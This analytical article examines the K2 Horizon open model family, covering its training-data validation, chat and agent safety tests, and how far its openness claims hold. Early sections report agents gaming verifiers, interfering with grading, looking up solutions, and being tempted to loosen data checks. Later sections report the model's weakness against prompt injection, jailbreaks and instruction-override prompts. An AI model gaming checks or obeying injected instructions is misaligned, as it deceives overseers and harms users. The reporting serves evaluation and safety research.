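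The team first searched the verifiers for patterns that indicate shortcuts, but agents evaded the search by writing the same shortcuts in other forms. It then had a language model read each verifier and its run record to confirm that the verifier ran real tests and got different results for the original and corrected programs. About 64,000 environments passed validation, and the team rated 38,000 of them good enough for reinforcement learning.

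The team also audited a separate set of 9,220 science tasks for ways to earn full marks without doing the work. The largest group of problems came from the machines the tasks ran on. Agents had administrator rights in the same environment as the verifier, so they could interfere with the grading. The team removed those rights and had the verifier stop any leftover programs and clear the reward folder before grading. The problem no longer appeared in later audits.

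A mistake with access rights was potentially more serious, because it affected reinforcement learning itself. The team gave the agents' workspaces a GitHub token so that the agents could make more requests to the site. At first the token also gave access to IFM's private repositories, where agents could find solutions to the tasks they were practising on. Any agent that found a solution this way would have been rewarded for looking it up. *K2-Horizon* does not explain how the team discovered or fixed the error, how many attempts it affected, or whether the team discarded them. The flagship later searched for solutions on Terminal-Bench too, but nothing shows that it learned to do so from this error.

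The coding agents that helped the team prepare data also needed watching. When the program that checks training examples rejected most of a dataset, the easiest way for an agent to get more examples accepted was to loosen the checks. The team put a warning at the top of the program not to change its rules unless the user types a secret word. The warning doesn't block changes, so it works only if agents obey it.

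### Safety in conversation

The K2 Team tested all six models on 88 sets of English prompts from 65 published datasets. Each set had up to 200 prompts, and each model had 16,458 scored answers. Some prompts ask directly for something harmful. Others are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards, and some are harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers. The team ran the same tests on K2-V2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

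The flagship scored the same as K2-V2 overall, but the two models have different weaknesses. The scores below are averages out of 100, and higher is better.

| Area | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 91.8 | 96.7 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 82.8 | 91.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 80.0 | 63.7 |

K2 Horizon refuses fewer harmless requests than K2-V2, but it still declines about half of the hardest ones. The trade-off is weaker resistance to jailbreaks, where the shortfall more than doubled, from 3.3 to 8.2 points, though the team describes the loss of robustness as modest.

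The flagship scored 97.6 on general harmful requests, higher than both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scored lower than Kimi K3 on bias, on cybersecurity and privacy, and on answering harmless requests. Overall, it scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its weakest results were on prompts that try to override or extract its instructions, on jailbreaks that give it a persona, and on requests for help with cyberattacks, where it scored 76. These weaknesses were about the same at every model size, so the team attributes them to the training recipe. The 0.9B model scored 87.3 on general harmful requests, about five times as far below a perfect score as the flagship.

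The team also wrote tests about the UAE. The flagship refused 99.5 percent of harmful requests involving government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure, compared with 96 percent for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The team also asked leading questions about controversial subjects, for which it wanted balanced answers rather than refusals. The flagship declined 12 percent of these and answered 71 percent with complete neutrality. *K2-Horizon* prints none of the prompts, so readers can't judge where the team, which works at a state university, drew the line between a harmful request and legitimate criticism.

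The team acknowledges that all of these scores probably overstate how well the models would resist a determined attacker, because the tests used fixed prompts and gave each one to each model only once. A real attacker can read a refusal and try again. Outsiders had already got past K2 Think's safeguards in 2025.

### Safety as an agent

The agent tests consist of 311 tasks in web browsers, code, file systems and other tools. In 194 of them, the user openly asks for something harmful. In another 40, the user's request is harmless, but a web page, file or tool output contains hidden instructions to do harm, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Twenty more approach a harmful goal over several turns, and 57 are ordinary tasks that the agent should complete. Every model ran in the same agent software with the same tools and permissions.

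For most of the harmful tasks, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated from 0 to 3 how much usable help the agent gave. The team counts ratings of 0 and 1 as safe because they mean the agent provided nothing a person could act on. The figures below are percentages.

| Measure | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe outcome, openly harmful requests | 66.0 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 |
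| Safe outcome, prompt injection | 37.5 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Safe outcome, all harmful tasks | 58.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 86.0 | 77.2 | 89.5 | 86.0 |

The flagship gave usable help in about 42 percent of the harmful tasks. It did 13 points worse than GLM-5.2, a gap too large to be chance, but under prompt injection it trailed the other two models by only one task. GLM-5.2 completed fewer of the ordinary tasks than K2 Horizon, but Kimi K3 was both safer and more useful, so greater usefulness does not fully explain K2 Horizon's weaker safety.

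Prompt injection was the worst problem. The flagship fully refused in only one of the 40 cases, and 25 ended in substantial harm or usable progress towards it. This matters even to users with no bad intentions, because an agent that reads e-mail or web pages will process text written by strangers.

The flagship also did badly when harmful requests called for actions rather than words. It fully refused 84.3 percent of requests in the general category, which are mostly explicit. But it refused only 30 percent of malicious file-system tasks, compared with 85 percent for GLM-5.2, and 23.1 percent of malicious code tasks, about as badly as the other models. The K2 Team calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the words used in an attack and often misses what its own actions would do. Part of the reason may be that none of the five specialists described earlier was trained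 to refuse dangerous work.

Model size made little difference to safety. The 32B model had safe outcomes in 59.1 percent of the harmful tasks, slightly more than the flagship, but it completed only 66.7 percent of the ordinary ones. Some of its safe outcomes were therefore probably cases where it was unable to complete the harmful task.

The team concludes that the three largest models are suitable for chat if developers test them for their own use and add outside safeguards. It recommends that agents have a human check on important actions and tight limits on access to files and code. Its results do not support using a model of any size unattended or with broad permissions. This is a frank conclusion about models built mainly for agentic work. It is hard to reconcile with MBZUAI's advertising at the launch two months earlier, which described the models as "Ready to Deploy from Edge to Enterprise".

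### Does full openness make this better or worse?

MBZUAI presents openness as a way to let researchers and institutions everywhere inspect the models, which is an advantage for safety research. Someone who wants to know why the flagship misses harmful actions can compare checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, much as Qian and colleagues did with Amber. Because the weak points are similar at every size, a university could test a fix on the 3.7B model before anyone pays to apply it to the flagship.

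Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model, both on its developer's service, which filters requests, and on another company's machines without the filter. An outsider could not have run the unfiltered test on a closed model.

But people with bad intentions can run the unfiltered version too. A company that hosts a closed model can block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. IFM cannot do any of this to a downloaded copy, even if it later finds a dangerous flaw. The safeguards that the K2 Team recommends will protect well-meaning users from prompt injection, but a malicious user will leave them out. Such a user can also fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, or start from a checkpoint that has had less safety training.

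Most of this risk comes from the weights, which are also public for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The data, code and logs are mainly useful for understanding a model or rebuilding it, and rebuilding a large one takes more computing power than most attackers have. Publishing them along with the weights therefore probably helps researchers more than it helps attackers.

It is harder to say whether IFM should publish the weights at all. As with K2-65B, people could already download a better model when K2 Horizon's flagship came out, so its release probably adds little to what an attacker can do. This argument gets weaker as IFM gets closer to its goal of matching the best models. And if every developer relied on it, no developer would have to find out what these models make possible.

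The K2 Team did not test whether the model would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it also left out deception, persuasion and other risks of advanced models. In describing its safety tests, the team mentions no risk policy and no level of capability at which IFM would withhold the weights. For an open model, tests of dangerous abilities matter more than refusal rates, because refusals show how the model behaves as IFM trained it, and an attacker can retrain it and use whatever abilities it has.

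## Is K2 Horizon as open as the institute says?

IFM has published enough about K2 Horizon's pre-training for outsiders to study it closely, which is rare for models this large. It has not published most of the data for mid-training and post-training, the stages in which the models learned to work as agents. MBZUAI claimed in September that every model came with its training data. That was premature for the flagship and is still only partly true.

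### From September to November

In its 3 September announcement, MBZUAI promised weights, code, training data and methods for all six models. Hector Liu added that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". But the model cards on Hugging Face were inconsistent. On the 7B's card, IFM described the intermediate checkpoints, data and code as already public, but on the cards for the 36B-A4B and the flagship, it wrote that these "will be released".

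The German site KIberblick tried the links the next day and reported the results in *K2 Horizon* (2026). The cards linked to one dataset for pre-training and one for mid-training. Both links returned a permission error, and neither dataset was among IFM's 17 public ones. Some data was available under other names. IFM's *Pretrain-Behaviors*, the page for one of five pre-training datasets, showed sample rows on 4 September. IFM's *SFT-Reasoning*, the page for another dataset, still had a request for data files on 3 September, so that dataset was probably empty at launch.

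IFM promised less in its own launch post than MBZUAI did in its announcement. According to KIberblick, IFM promised training data or the recipes for making it. IFM has since kept most of that promise.

### What people can download

The table's November column comes from the inventory in *K2-Horizon*, which links to each item. No outsider seems to have published a check of the full list.

| Item | At launch | November inventory | Licence |
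|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | All six models | All six models | Apache 2.0 |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Public for the 7B, according to its card; promised for the flagship and the 36B-A4B | 380, with 36 to 70 per model | Apache 2.0 |
| Pre-training data | Linked dataset closed; part of the data visible elsewhere | Five datasets, 21.6 terabytes | Apache 2.0, except web text (CC BY 4.0) |
| Mid- and post-training data | Linked mid-training dataset closed | No datasets; programs for generating some of it again | None |
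| Training and evaluation code | Public for the 7B, according to its card; training code promised for the flagship and the 36B-A4B | 17 repositories, which also cover data preparation | Apache 2.0 |
| Training logs | Promised | 58 runs | Not specified |

CC BY 4.0 lets people reuse the web text if they credit IFM. But IFM can only license its own rights in the collection, and the people who wrote the original pages keep theirs.

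The name of the SFT-Reasoning dataset is misleading. Its page describes the data as prepared for supervised fine-tuning, but *K2-Horizon* says both parts are text that IFM used in pre-training. Someone who downloads the dataset will not get the examples used to train the flagship to work in a terminal.

### What IFM has not shared

Some of the missing pre-training data comes from public datasets of web text, code, mathematics and instructions, which IFM leaves people to download from their makers under the original licences. *K2-Horizon* lists about 9.4 trillion tokens of such text, roughly 80 percent of it from NVIDIA. The K2 Team had prepared this much text, but the models did not necessarily train on all of it.

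The multilingual text is harder to replace. The team prepared about 1.9 trillion tokens in 17 languages and does not redistribute any. Most of the sources are public, but the Arabic text includes the corpus assembled for the Jais models, which combines web pages, books, news and other collections. A list of sources is not enough to rebuild the exact corpus.

For mid- and post-training, the team used 106 million documents and records of agents at work, totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. Its own programs produced three quarters of the agent records. In the abstract, the team promises to release "every pipeline" that built the data, but the inventory lists no repository for several of them, including those for tool use, web browsing, data science and learning when to decline a question. The team describes these pipelines in prose, so an outsider would have to recreate the programs.

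K2 Horizon is less open in this respect than its predecessor. LLM360's *K2-V2* collection on Hugging Face includes the mid-training data and the 9.5 million fine-tuning examples. The K2 Horizon inventory gives no reason for the change. Copyright may explain part of it, since IFM built some office tasks from about 115,000 files it collected from public websites. But copyright wouldn't explain why IFM withheld all of the examples.

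The missing data also limits what outsiders can check. The ETH Zurich researchers could find test problems in K2 Think's training data because its post-training datasets were public. Nobody outside IFM can search most of K2 Horizon's post-training data in the same way. That search would be useful because IFM modelled some of its training tasks on tests whose scores it reports. Its office tasks are inspired by GDPval, its questions about several long documents follow AA-LCR, and its examples of declining to answer use the prompt from AA-Omniscience. Building similar tasks is legitimate, but outsiders can't tell how closely these match the tests.

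### Could a stranger reproduce a model?

Whether K2 Horizon is as open as the institute says depends on what "reproduce" means. Inspecting the release takes few resources, repeating part of the training takes more, and making the same model again is impossible.

The table below estimates what some of this work would take. The GPU estimates use the same H200 speed and hourly price as before. The download times assume a steady connection of one gigabit per second.

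| Task | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Download the published pre-training data | 21.6 terabytes, two days |
| Download all 70 checkpoints of the 7B | About 1.3 terabytes, three hours |
| Download all 68 checkpoints of the flagship | About 52 terabytes, five days |
| Repeat the 0.9B's pre-training | 18,000 GPU-hours, $55,000 |
| Repeat the 7B's pre-training | 630,000 GPU-hours, $1.9 million |
| Repeat the flagship's pre-training | 1.5 million GPU-hours, at least $4.5 million |

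A university can therefore inspect a lot without training anything. It could follow one ability through the 7B's checkpoints, or search the published text for test questions. IFM prepared 208 benchmarks for this kind of search but removed matching documents only for the 18 whose results it reports, so anyone testing the models on the others should run their own search. IFM's search also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

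Outsiders can also restart training from a checkpoint. The inventory does not list optimizer states, which Amber's release also lacked, but training can restart without them. IFM itself discarded the flagship's optimizer state between the two phases of pre-training and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. An outsider could do the same to test a new data mix on the 7B, though the result would not be an exact continuation of IFM's run.

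The 0.9B is the only model that most universities could afford to pre-train. *K2-Horizon* charts the data mix for the four middle-sized models and the flagship's second phase, but not for the 0.9B. The inventory also has no entry for the order of the training text for any of the models. LLM360's original standard includes that order, which researchers need for experiments like the one on Amber's memorisation.

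An outsider repeating the whole process would then have to regenerate the later data. The main teacher models have open weights, so this wouldn't require a subscription to a closed model, but it would require enough GPUs to run very large models. IFM also made about 5 million requests to Keenable, a web search service, and trained its search specialist with two other services, Serper and Jina. It ran the agents' workspaces on AWS. Some of the reasoning tasks came from outside vendors that the K2 Team does not name in its account of that training. The search fees are probably small compared with the GPU costs, but search results and live websites change, so the same request may return different pages a year later.

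Even with the same inputs, the teacher models would generate different examples, because they pick each token partly at random. Training isn't exactly repeatable either, as the flagship's restarts near step 199,500 showed. A reasonable goal would be a model with similar abilities, not identical weights.

The K2 Team says the release provides "a complete, transparent recipe for reproducing frontier models". This is nearly right for pre-training, apart from the gaps in the data, but too strong for the finished agents. An experienced lab could build something comparable from the report, though it would have to supply the missing programs and make many choices of its own. No outside group has yet shown that the recipe works.

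### Is it open-source AI?

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition requires developers to release the weights and complete training code for people to use, study, change and share. Developers do not have to publish all of the training data, but they must give enough information about it for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This includes where to get any data that is public or available from third parties, whether free or for a fee.

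OSI's rule is a compromise. Its supporters argue that some useful data, such as medical records, can't be public, and that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on it. The Free Software Foundation is stricter and says the training data must also respect users' freedom. Critics of OSI's rule point out that a description of data is a poor substitute for the data when someone wants to learn why a model behaves as it does.

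LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder were among the few models that passed OSI's own tests of the definition. On a strict reading, K2 Horizon falls slightly short. Its Apache 2.0 licence meets the requirement for the weights, and the description of its data is unusually detailed. But OSI also asks for the complete code and the sources of third-party data, and K2 Horizon's pipeline code is missing and its vendors are unnamed. IFM could fix both problems without publishing more training text.

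The gap is much larger under LLM360's own standard, which calls for releasing the data itself. "Fully open" fairly describes most of the pre-training release, but not the finished models. vLLM's guide calls K2 Horizon an "open-weight" family, which understates how much IFM has published.

### How do other open models compare?

Several other projects publish much more than weights. They include Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit; Apertus, from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre; and Nemotron 3, from NVIDIA.

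| Model family | Largest model | Pre-training data | Data for later stages | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon | 375B-A23B | Large part public; other sources named | Mostly recipes | Yes |
| K2-V2 | 70B | Mostly public | Public | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | 32B | Public | Public | Yes |
| Apertus | 70B | Public sources, with scripts to rebuild the mix | Fine-tuning data public | Yes |
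| Nemotron 3 | 550B-A55B | Large part public | Large part public | No comparable series known |

Olmo 3 is the better choice for tracing a finished model's behaviour back to its training examples, because Ai2 published the data for every stage of training. Anyone worried about the rights to the data may prefer Apertus, whose team trained only on openly available data and respected website owners' requests not to be crawled, even when those requests came after the pages had been collected.

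NVIDIA's policy for Nemotron 3 is to publish the data it has the right to redistribute, and K2 Horizon has benefited from this. IFM lists 30 public datasets that it converted for mid- and post-training, with 16.6 million usable examples. By the counts in *K2-Horizon*, 93 percent of these come from NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets. NVIDIA has therefore shared more post-training data with IFM than IFM has released from K2 Horizon. IFM is more open than NVIDIA about the training process, since it publishes hundreds of checkpoints and the logs of its failures.

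### Is it the largest fully open release?

MBZUAI called K2 Horizon the "largest fully open model release in AI history". The flagship has far more parameters than Apertus or Olmo 3. It also has more than BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an international research collaboration released in 2022 with its code, logs and checkpoints. Nemotron 3 Ultra is the obvious problem for the claim, because IFM's own table on Hugging Face lists it at 550 billion parameters, almost 50% more than the flagship.

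MBZUAI can answer that NVIDIA publishes no comparable record of the training, but both NVIDIA and IFM publish only part of their data. Nemotron 3 Ultra has the better claim if a release has to include all the data that the developer can legally share. If it has to include the text for every training stage, neither model qualifies, and the largest remaining candidates have about 70 billion parameters. K2 Horizon comes first only if the definition requires checkpoints, logs and a large part of the pre-training data but accepts recipes instead of text for the later stages.

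That definition is defensible, though convenient for IFM. The flagship did not meet even it on launch day, because its checkpoints and most of the promised records were not yet public.

The answer also depends on how one measures size. The Apertus team trained its 70B model on 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as the flagship's pre-training. The six K2 Horizon models together took more operations than the two Apertus models, so if size means training compute, the claim is stronger for the K2 Horizon family than for its largest model.

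### Who has used the checkpoints and data?

No published outside study appears to have used K2 Horizon's intermediate checkpoints or training data yet, but software projects have worked with the finished models. SGLang, a program for running language models, has a *K2-Horizon* guide with tested settings for all six models. The guide specifies a fixed version of each model's weights, which helps people repeat a test after IFM updates a model.

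It is too early to conclude much from this. The full inventory appeared only in November, and the studies that used Amber took months or longer to come out. KIberblick counted 151 to 220 downloads per model on the day after launch, but that is also weak evidence about research use.

The earlier K2-V2 release suggests that the data may attract more interest than the models. In December 2025, LLM360's *K2-V2* collection showed about 55,000 downloads for the TxT360 corpus, 5,340 for the chat model and 357 for the base model. Automated downloads can inflate such counts, and TxT360 had been available for more than a year. Still, a corpus has more potential users than K2-V2's checkpoints because it can be used to train any model.
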